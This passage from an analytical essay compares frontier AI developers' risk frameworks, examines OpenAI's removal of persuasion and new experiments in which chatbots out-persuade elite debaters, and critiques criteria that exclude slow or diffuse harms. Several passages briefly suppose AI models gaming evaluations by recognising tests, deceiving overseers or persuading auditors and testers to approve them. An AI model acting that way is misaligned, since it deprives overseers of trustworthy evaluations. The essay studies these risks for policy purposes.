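Security priorities don't explain why AI R&D is on the list, since that concern came from AI researchers. They also don't explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because governments have long treated foreign election interference as a security problem.

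### The ease of measuring some risks

The lists may look alike because developers kept the risks they could test for. If so, we would expect developers to have said that measurement mattered to them, and risks with good tests to have stayed on the lists longer than risks without them.

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had focused on the catastrophes it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. In 2025 OpenAI made measurability a formal condition for tracking a risk. Together with the reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for setting aside structural risks, these statements explain much of why slow, indirect harms were left off the lists.

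Measurability explains later changes much less well. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported separate evaluations of autonomous replication, biology and hacking, according to *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A model would cross the replication threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, and it passed a task by succeeding at least one time in ten. That is easy to count, though the institute pointed out that it is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Later that year, Anthropic nevertheless replaced that threshold with the one for AI R&D, which it still finds hard to define.

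Lawmakers seem less constrained by what testers can measure. The EU's Code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, though few good tests for it exist. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades models on the Code's four risks, includes tests in which a model is asked for a nationality's role models or for political leaders' approval ratings. The answers could reveal political bias, but they don't show whether the model could change anyone's mind.

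### Borrowing between developers

Borrowing is the best-documented explanation because companies acknowledged some of it. If borrowing shaped the lists, we would expect later frameworks to credit earlier ones or share their structure and wording.

Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, was developing with ARC Evals, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content of its own outline. He had also co-written the list of nine capabilities. Anthropic developed its tests for autonomous replication in consultation with him and ARC Evals, which already specialised in such tests. So autonomous replication was probably prominent in 2023 partly because one small group had worked out how to test for it.

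In December 2023, OpenAI acknowledged other companies' policies and the July commitments. In footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI says that its use of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks.

Both footnotes are about method, so they don't show that OpenAI copied anyone's list. OpenAI tracked AI self-improvement, which Meta did not. But a company that borrows another's criteria may well end up with a similar list, because the criteria determine which risks qualify. That may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI introduced its criteria and dropped persuasion from its list in the same revision. The footnote doesn't show whether OpenAI applied the criteria first or had already decided which risks to keep.

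Two months after OpenAI published its five criteria, the Frontier Model Forum described four features of risks that belong in a framework. All four closely match OpenAI's criteria, and only measurability has no counterpart in the Forum's list. OpenAI may have influenced the Forum, or the Forum's discussions may have influenced OpenAI, which says it takes the Forum's feedback into account. Both may also have drawn on Meta, which is a Forum member.

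In October 2024, Anthropic named conversations through the Forum as one of the reasons for its choice of risks. Companies were therefore talking through the Forum at least eight months before it declared a consensus. Those conversations were private, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed anyone's list. Anthropic also credited commissioned research, expert forecasters and its own discussions, and didn't say which mattered most.

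### Separate study of the same evidence

Even if developers borrowed their lists, they may have agreed about biology because the danger is real. In 2023, ARC Evals cited biologists who had argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that held back earlier weapons programmes. By then, Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and found it below its danger threshold. The UK institute's later result on virus-recovery instructions strengthens the case for keeping biology on the list.

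That finding came two years too late to explain how biology got onto the lists. When OpenAI published its first thresholds, it called them speculative and said that the empirical study of catastrophic AI risk was just beginning. The companies' agreement was mostly about forecasts, and people who read the same papers and talk to one another can easily make the same forecast.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted more independently when they later took dangers off their lists. They disagreed about whether cyberattacks needed a threshold, and they demoted replication for different reasons. If one company had simply followed the other, they would probably have agreed on more of these decisions.

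People outside this circle who arrived at the same list would be better evidence of independent discovery. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most promising candidate, but it probably drew on the work of Shevlane and colleagues, directly or through others. It published its list in July 2025, more than two years after theirs, and six of its seven risk areas correspond to items on the list of nine. The seventh, collusion between AI systems, is among the behaviours that Shevlane and colleagues wanted separate tests to look for. The Shanghai list is closer to theirs than OpenAI's 2025 list is. Still, Chinese researchers could have reached many of the same worries on their own, and the resemblance alone doesn't show whether they did.

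The same problem affects surveys of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a category for AI with dangerous capabilities. Its description names eight of the nine, including persuasion, political strategy and situational awareness, in almost the same words as in 2023. Only long-horizon planning is missing. The longer list has clearly survived among researchers while companies were shortening theirs. But the experts were responding to a category that someone had already written, so they did not come up with it independently.

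## Why was persuasion dropped, and where has it come back?

Persuasion stayed on researchers' lists after OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025. Neither Anthropic nor Google had a threshold for it at the time. Five months later Google added one for what it calls "harmful manipulation", and in 2026 OpenAI named the same danger again in the document it wrote to comply with the law. Both companies thought society could defend itself against persuasive AI to some extent, but they drew different conclusions from that. Experiments published since then have made it harder to decide whether a framework should cover persuasion.

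### Sixteen months on OpenAI's list

OpenAI (2023) defined persuasion as convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through fixed text or conversation. Strong persuasion is rare because it usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce persuasive content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could replace.

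| Level | The model is as persuasive as | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible effect, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a random person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
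| Critical | Something that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. A High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release, just as a High rating for biological weapons would have.

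The low end of the scale was easier to apply than the high end. Testers can compare a model's essay with an op-ed, but they can't easily recruit a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI didn't define the term, and such a person's influence would depend a lot on fame, money and followers, which a model doesn't have.

OpenAI never rated its models above Medium for persuasion. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, it rated its flagship model of 2024 borderline Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, published in February 2025, covers a tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated it Medium in all four categories and used three tests to assess persuasion.

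OpenAI's ChangeMyView test used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored replies from models and other Reddit users on a scale of 1 to 5. A model's reply had an 80–90% chance of beating a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI said it had not yet seen models perform far better than people, which it defined as performance above the 95th percentile.

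In the other two tests, the target was GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, a model played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. Deep research got a payment in 36% of games. In MakeMeSay, a model tried to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without noticing. Deep research won 24% of games and the smaller o3-mini won 62%, so scores on this test did not always rise with general ability.

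None of the three tests recorded whether a person had changed their mind. The raters in ChangeMyView judged how persuasive a reply looked but weren't asked whether it had changed their minds.

OpenAI also argued that deep research was too slow, expensive and verbose for mass persuasion. It added that the real-world danger depends on things its tests didn't measure, such as how a propagandist personalises content and spreads it. Many of the influence operations it had detected relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach, which might have led to better tests, but seven weeks later it removed the category.

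### OpenAI's case for removal

In its new framework, OpenAI gave three reasons for dropping persuasion. It believed that many of the challenges of AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It already had usage rules and teams investigating misuse. It also said persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria.

On society's part in the solution, OpenAI pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for laws on the subject in Florida and California. Such records help people recognise a fabricated video, but they do much less about a chatbot that argues well, because it can persuade people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

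OpenAI's rules and investigations do more, within the limits described earlier. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the change, lists the same measures but does not explain how the company would notice a sudden jump in a model's persuasive ability. In the framework, OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being, but it set no threshold for this work.

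The third reason is the least clear, because OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. In the same sentence it referred to its definition of severe harm, so that was probably the main obstacle. Under this definition, propaganda that swung a national election would count as severe only if deaths or enormous losses followed. Yet in 2023 OpenAI had cited dramatic effects on elections as the reason for its High threshold.

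OpenAI kept some parts of the old category. In 2023 it had put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access) under persuasion. In 2025 it put deception that undermines safeguards into a research category and mentioned social engineering in its definition of long-range autonomy. It mostly dropped from the framework the dangers to the public from propaganda, election interference and large-scale manipulation.

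### The objections

Several experts criticised the removal in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a *Fortune* article. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called "downgrading deception" a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. OpenAI was still studying whether models deceive its own overseers, so his objection applies mainly to deception of the public. He also wondered whether the company was just chasing revenue, but offered no evidence.

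Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution and other policy organisations, argued that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to some individuals, such as children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Her argument is better understood as an objection to OpenAI's definition of severe harm than as an answer to its point about severity. A company that counts only thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage will miss many serious injuries to particular people. OpenAI would reply that other parts of its safety work cover those injuries, as its tests for self-harm and emotional reliance partly do.

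An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release, and that its risk was more amorphous and ambivalent than that of biological weapons or hacking. Persuasion can do good, as when chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but biology and hacking skills have good uses too, and OpenAI describes all its tracked categories as dual-use. The difficulty of testing was a better reason in 2025, when OpenAI's own tests were as indirect as those described above.

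The most detailed criticism of the decision to drop persuasion came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had praised OpenAI for including it in 2023. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) replies to OpenAI's reasons one by one.

He accepted that society has a part to play but denied that this excused OpenAI. A model at the old Critical level could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and no public response could cope with that, even one prepared in advance. He thought the same was true of High. The argument is sound for Critical, because the definition assumes that people's defences have failed. It is weaker for High, because rival campaigns, journalists and courts already limit what very influential people can do.

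Mowshowitz thought the only technical reason to remove persuasion was the criterion that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He agreed that a danger people can deal with after it appears may not belong in the framework. But he argued that persuasion could be different, because people who had been persuaded wouldn't want to reverse the effect. A sufficiently persuasive model could also convince its testers that it wasn't persuasive. In his view, OpenAI was considering today's mundane, reversible harms, although the framework was meant for anticipating future ones.

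Later experiments give some support to OpenAI's position on reversibility, since the effects of a single conversation mostly faded within months. But these experiments can't settle the disagreement, because Mowshowitz was worried about models far more persuasive than any that exist.

His strongest point concerns timing. OpenAI put nuclear weapons in its research categories even though it thought the physical barriers to building them were high. It had described Critical persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states, which seems to fit a research category easily. Yet it left persuasion out of the research categories too, and gave no separate reason.

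Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be a troubling trend if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems were approaching them. The timing of OpenAI's change fits that concern, because GPT-4o had received its highest rating for persuasion and deep research had since reached a firm Medium. But no published result suggests that OpenAI was about to rate a model High for persuasion. On the company's most relevant test, its models had not passed the threshold it associated with performance far beyond human level.

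### Google's threshold

Version 3.0 of Google's framework, dated 22 September 2025 on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. Google defined this as misuse of a model's manipulative power to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had built new tests for it.

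Google kept the threshold in version 3.1, published in April 2026, but labelled it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of its interactions with them, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so an influence campaign that would have been just as harmful without the technology doesn't count.

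If a model reaches the threshold, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have it approved before releasing the model to the public. Google also recommends security level 2+, which is meant to protect against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It raised its standard for all misuse risks to this level in version 3.1, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, so the recommendation for manipulation is the same as for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

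Google says it does not ask for more security because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly than harm from other misuse, and because social defences against large-scale manipulation are viable. OpenAI's first reason for dropping persuasion was similar, but Google used the reasoning to limit safeguards rather than to drop the category. Google's conclusion follows more easily, because a company can rely on society to absorb some of the harm and still want to know how much harm to expect.

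The threshold has two gaps. First, Google introduced lower tracked levels in version 3.1 but didn't set one for manipulation, so the framework has no level for manipulation that could do significant but lesser harm. Its "alert thresholds" prompt an assessment and a response plan when a model may be nearing a critical level, but they give early warning of severe harm only. Second, Google treats manipulation purely as misuse by people with bad intentions. A model that manipulated its own overseers would fall under misalignment instead, and a company that used its own model to influence the public would probably fall outside the framework.

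### Back on OpenAI's list, without tiers

When OpenAI removed persuasion, the EU seemed to be moving the same way. Goldman and Kahn reported that some Members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice, which had made mandatory tests for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary. But the final Code of July 2025 required signatories to assess manipulation. OpenAI signed it, so it had to return to the subject.

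OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. These are largely the dangers that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

OpenAI does much less about manipulation than about the other three risks on its legal list. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but says it is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation. In its section on manipulation, it writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't define a tier there.

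OpenAI and Google both call their approach exploratory. Google has specified a condition that would require it to act, whereas OpenAI has committed to assessing a risk without saying what result would concern it.

OpenAI justifies dropping persuasion by arguing that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators recognise them by conduct, such as networks of fake accounts posting in coordination, which no test of the model alone would reveal. But OpenAI also watches for hackers among its users and still tests whether its models can hack. Monitoring can't show in advance that the next model will be much more persuasive than the last, or catch someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

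### Champions, canvassers and chatbots

By the time OpenAI published that document, researchers had collected most of the data for a much better test than the ones OpenAI had used. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. The researchers preregistered their main analyses. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, supported the experiments.

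Earlier studies had shown that chatbots could shift voters' preferences and either strengthen or weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2025 experiment in *Science*, also led by Hackenburg, models changed political opinions most when they supplied a lot of information. The new experiments used that strategy to test whether AI could beat skilled people who badly wanted to win.

In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

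The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves and were paid to research them. For a middle group, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also hired professional canvassers, most of whom had held thousands of conversations in their careers. The best performers in every group except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000.

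| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect clearly larger than the AI's average.

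For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read their old conversations, and saw how much each one had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

Unrestricted models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and whether the claims were true mattered little. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims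 were inaccurate.

This result undercuts part of OpenAI's reasoning about deep research, which it had considered too verbose for mass persuasion. In these experiments, the AI's advantage seems to have come from long messages packed with claims. OpenAI was probably right about speed, since its tool was slow and Hackenburg's models answered almost instantly. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much each mattered.

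The AI won by giving people more reasons than a human can type, some of them false, and didn't seem to rely on finding psychological weaknesses. A developer could reduce that danger by making its models more accurate. Accuracy varied widely between the models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for over several years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence, about three times as much.

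Persuasion has therefore become easier to test than the anonymous researcher suggested in 2025. Most of the expense in these experiments came from testing whether AI could beat experts. A developer that only wanted to compare a new model with its predecessor would not need the debaters. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes would cost roughly £2,800, plus pay for the time participants spent answering questions. That is much less than a laboratory study of biological weapons would cost. But the test would measure persuasion in a short text chat, which is only loosely related to large-scale harm.

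### What was left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their views again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people replied, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

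When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results.

A lasting effect of two points from a 14-minute chat is more impressive than it looks, and participants were probably not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But it falls far short of permanently changing a population's mind. Most of the effect faded on its own, which is the best evidence so far for OpenAI's view that people can deal with the danger of persuasion after it appears.

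The decay matters less when the persuader chooses the timing. A campaign that wanted to swing a vote would start its conversations in the last week and wouldn't care what people believed ten months later. A fraudster needs to convince a victim only until the money has gone. For both, the 13 points measured straight after the conversation are a better guide than the two points that remained, although the researchers measured opinions on policies, not votes or payments to criminals.

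Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. This may be the most important open question, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and OpenAI's investigators had found that real influence operations often relied on repeated exposure. The small lasting effect could grow if each conversation added to the last, or shrink if people became bored or suspicious.

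### From a paid chat to a whole country

OpenAI's 2023 scale assumed that models would make skilled persuasion nearly free, and the experiments support that. A campaign of a million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours. Human persuaders would cost £2.8 million at the £12 an hour that the researchers paid random members of the public, or about £33 million at the £140 an hour that the canvassers received. An AI would cost a small fraction of either sum and, judging by the experiments, be more persuasive.

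The campaign would still have to find a million people willing to chat for 14 minutes. The participants in the experiments had volunteered and were paid. Outside a study, most people ignore political messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. AI makes persuasion cheaper but does little to get people's attention. Platforms' identity checks may also keep out some automated persuaders. Labelling messages as AI-generated looks less promising, since research hasn't found that it makes them less persuasive.

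Some people may be easier to reach and influence than others, as Radsch feared. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among the better informed). But all the participants were adults who spoke fluent English, so the experiments provide no evidence about children. The researchers also tested only text between strangers, and a friend, a doctor or someone speaking face to face might do better against an AI.

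The AI was clearly more persuasive than a conversation with a random person, which was one of the standards for Medium on OpenAI's old scale. High meant being as persuasive as a country-wide change agent. It's unclear whether a model that beats champion debaters by text meets that standard, because no one said how to measure such a person. OpenAI would still have had to decide, and a High rating would have stopped it from releasing the model until its safeguards brought the rating down. The company's present framework doesn't require that decision.

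The results fall well short of OpenAI's current definition of severe harm, because no one can trace a path from shifting opinions on a UK policy, or raising 21 pence for charity, to thousands of deaths. The experiments also did not test the ability that defined the old Critical level, which was getting people to act against their own interests. The results would probably not cross Google's threshold either, because it also requires additional harm on a severe scale.

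There are plausible routes to that scale, and each depends on something the researchers haven't measured. Automated persuasion could make fraud much more productive, but getting people to give £1 to a respected charity is a poor test of whether AI could defraud a pensioner of their savings. It could discourage people from following public-health advice, a decision with higher stakes than any in the study. A misaligned model could persuade its auditors to approve it, but they would be a few well-informed professionals, who may be harder to persuade than online volunteers.

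Another concern is who controls the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns all have access to the same AI, its supplier could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the model will argue for. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning applies to its customers, and its investigators look for misuse by outsiders, so neither measure was designed to address influence by the supplier itself. The Model Spec is more relevant because it describes how OpenAI wants its own models to behave, but OpenAI writes it and can change it.

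On this evidence, OpenAI had a reasonable case for not giving persuasion the same status as biological weapons. It had a much weaker case for not studying persuasion within the framework at all, especially since researchers can test the main unknowns, which are the effects of repeated conversations and higher stakes. OpenAI is better placed than most to test them because it can see how people's conversations with its models develop over months.

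## Which kinds of risk do the entry criteria keep out?

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, it said the category did not fit its criteria. A danger must meet all five to become a tracked category. Meta (2025) had published four nearly identical criteria two months earlier, and kept them in the second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum describes four features of risks that suit a framework, but only as a guide. In the table, "frontier AI" means the most capable models.

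| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Staff can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The same, with at least one threat scenario that testers can simulate | A credible path, even if it is unlikely |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | Partly covered by "plausible" | No counterpart |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage |
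| Net new | Impossible at that scale, by that person or at that cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Impossible in the same respects without general-purpose AI | AI adds more than a similarly effective existing tool would |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right | The same | Impacts could be instantaneous or irreversible |

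Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies first list possible risks, from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. They then judge how likely and severe each risk is and whether it is acceptable, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. They don't have to be able to measure a danger before they list it. The EU's rough counterpart to "net new" is its requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most capable models.

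### How much harm counts

OpenAI says it set a high minimum so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Some minimum is reasonable, because without one almost any chatbot failure could call for a threshold. But OpenAI's dollar figure is about ten times the Forum's. The Forum points out that the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. California's law starts far lower, at a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

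Suppose criminals use a model to defraud two million people of $1,000 each. The damage is $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion threshold. If OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the damage is only 1% of that threshold. The criminals would have to defraud 200 million people of $1,000 each to reach it. The table compares this case with other invented ones.

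| Invented harm | California's figures | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign takes $1,000 from each of two million people ($2 billion) | Above | Far below |
| 1,000 separate frauds take the same total ($2 million each) | Below | Far below |
| 100 campaigns take $2 billion each ($200 billion) | Each one is above | Reached, if OpenAI adds them together |
| Bad medical advice kills one in 100,000 of a model's 500 million users (5,000 deaths, one at a time) | Below | Above |

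California's law might not count even the $2 billion campaign as catastrophic, because it covers theft by a model only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The second row doesn't qualify because the law counts each incident separately, even though the victims lose just as much. It is also unclear whether a year-long campaign against two million people counts as one incident or two million.

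OpenAI's figures don't require deaths to happen in a single incident, so deaths that happen one at a time can count. Its definition is therefore wider than California's in the last case, although its minimum is much higher. OpenAI doesn't say whether to add up the harm that separate people do with a model. It seems to do so for some dangers, since its High threshold for cyberattacks is partly about the growing volume of existing attacks, and its High threshold for biology is partly about how often terrorists would attack. The same reasoning would let 100 fraud campaigns count together.

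OpenAI uses a wider definition in its legal-compliance document. It gives the $1 billion incident as one example of severe harm, so the definition could also cover many smaller ones. OpenAI says this document and its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently because the framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks.

Meta lists fraud but gives no figure for how much harm would qualify, so nobody can tell whether a $2 billion fraud would count. One of its catastrophic outcomes is large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss" from scams, including "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks building a victim's trust before taking their savings. Meta looks for abilities such as running tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving stolen money past anti-laundering checks. Its interest may come partly from owning Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp,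 where scammers look for victims.

Some harms are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. The Forum quotes the definition of a catastrophe used by FEMA, the US emergency agency, which includes extraordinary disruption to national morale or government functions. An election whose result most of the public refused to accept might meet that definition, but it probably wouldn't meet OpenAI's.

OpenAI's minimum also specifies how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm a company will accept. All twelve scored below 25%.

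### Harms that nobody can describe or measure yet

Developers need a causal path to know what to test and which step to block. Without this criterion, a company could speculate endlessly. The Forum allows for unlikely paths, but warns developers against becoming "overly speculative" and admits that developers have little evidence to go on. The criterion excludes dangers nobody has thought of. It also makes it hard to include harm that arises when many people and AI systems affect one another, because there may be no single path to describe.

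OpenAI doesn't seem to apply the criterion evenly. It tracks AI self-improvement partly because a rapid acceleration "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". This worry is reasonable but less specific than the path OpenAI describes for a novice making a biological weapon.

Mowshowitz thinks a company can't protect itself by defending only against attacks it can describe in detail. He notes that OpenAI's 2023 framework had a separate category for unknown dangers, whereas OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once it learns of a new danger. By then the danger may already be in a released model. OpenAI could reply that no one can write a test for a danger that hasn't been described.

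Meta has partly addressed this problem. It rates a model Critical if the model would introduce new catastrophic risks that Meta can't adequately "characterize or bound" and can't mitigate in the planned release. This rule applies only if staff already suspect such a risk. Meta also holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, but an outcome must meet the four criteria to join the list.

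Measurability is easier to defend, because a company that can't measure a capability can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold. It might never act, or it might act whenever someone felt nervous. But the criterion also excludes harms that depend mainly on how many people use a model, because a capability test gives the same score whether the model has 1,000 users or 500 million. OpenAI's research categories are meant for dangers that need better tests, but a harm that comes from wide use may never have a capability test that tracks it closely.

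Meta got around this problem for loss of control, which it has added to its list since its first framework. It looks for the failure of two protections, the ability to evaluate a model before release and the ability to monitor it in use. For example, testers would check whether a model can recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour to pass. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow if these protections failed. It didn't try to list the possible catastrophes because it thought many of them could not reasonably be foreseen.

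That standard is looser than Meta's for biological weapons, which describes the attackers, their skills and what they make, but it still gives testers something to measure. Developers could treat persuasion the same way by testing whether people notice false claims, which participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely do.

### Harms that AI makes cheaper

OpenAI's "net new" criterion excludes harms that AI makes only slightly more common. Without it, a developer might block a model from repeating what anyone can find in a library, which would make the model less useful to honest users without making anyone safer. But an old crime can still count as new if frontier AI lets people commit it on a larger scale, at a lower cost or with less skill. AI probably makes many crimes cheaper, so the number that qualify depends heavily on how large the saving must be, and OpenAI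 doesn't give a figure.

The baseline for the comparison also matters. Meta's first framework compared a model with "existing tools and resources", which could include AI models already on the market. Suppose each generation of models makes a certain fraud 20% cheaper than the last. No single generation would look alarming, but after five generations the fraud would cost about a third of its original price (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". Meta's baseline is now a world without general-purpose AI, which largely solves the problem.

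A fixed starting point could hold back a careful developer while competitors release equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, as the Forum also mentions. Companies can also choose a convenient date. Mowshowitz pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI measures self-improvement against 2024, and argued that its models would already have been very close to the High threshold if it had used 2021, as it does for biology.

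### Slow harms

Developers can retrain or withdraw a model after they notice a problem, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest measures for harms that leave no time to do so. The Forum says that such risks typically come without adequate warning signs. A biological attack with a new agent is the clearest example.

Slow harms can meet OpenAI's criterion. OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which could take months to unfold, because it considers the harm potentially irremediable. The criterion excludes slow harms that people could feasibly remedy. Meta accepts that some of these may be catastrophic, and says that it uses other safety processes to deal with harms that "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable.

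It is hard to judge in advance which harms people could feasibly put right. Suppose the use of AI causes $20 billion of damage a year. If regulators recognise the cause and stop the damage after three years, the total is $60 billion. If experts argue about the cause for ten years, the total is $200 billion, which is enough to meet OpenAI's minimum. A company that judged the harm remediable at the start would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, even though the technology is the same.

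Slow harms are especially likely to cause such arguments. Each victim may lose only a little, and the damage usually has other possible causes, so people may not agree that there is a problem until it is large. Persuasion as Mowshowitz describes it would be an extreme case, since the victims wouldn't want a remedy. It would help if companies asked who would notice a slow harm and who could stop it, as well as whether a remedy exists.

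### Harms without an attacker

None of the five criteria mentions intent, but OpenAI's process largely leaves out harm that nobody intends. When OpenAI staff choose safeguards, they consider two main sources of harm, malicious users and misaligned models. Mowshowitz contrasts this with Google's approach, which also covers mistakes and the dangers of several AI agents interacting.

If thousands of businesses each do a little harm by using a model lawfully, the harm comes from neither malicious users nor misaligned models. Monitoring won't find an attacker to ban, and better-behaved models won't help, because the models are already following instructions. Meta's first framework was similarly limited to catastrophes that could be a "direct result" of developing or releasing a model.

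Companies have a good reason for this limit. A developer can control its own model but has little control over what its customers, their competitors or regulators do. If OpenAI blocked lawful uses because of their combined effect on society, it would be making decisions that most people would rather leave to legislators. But legislators need to know about the problem, and the developer may be the only organisation that can see how thousands of businesses use its model.

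### Is so narrow a filter justified?

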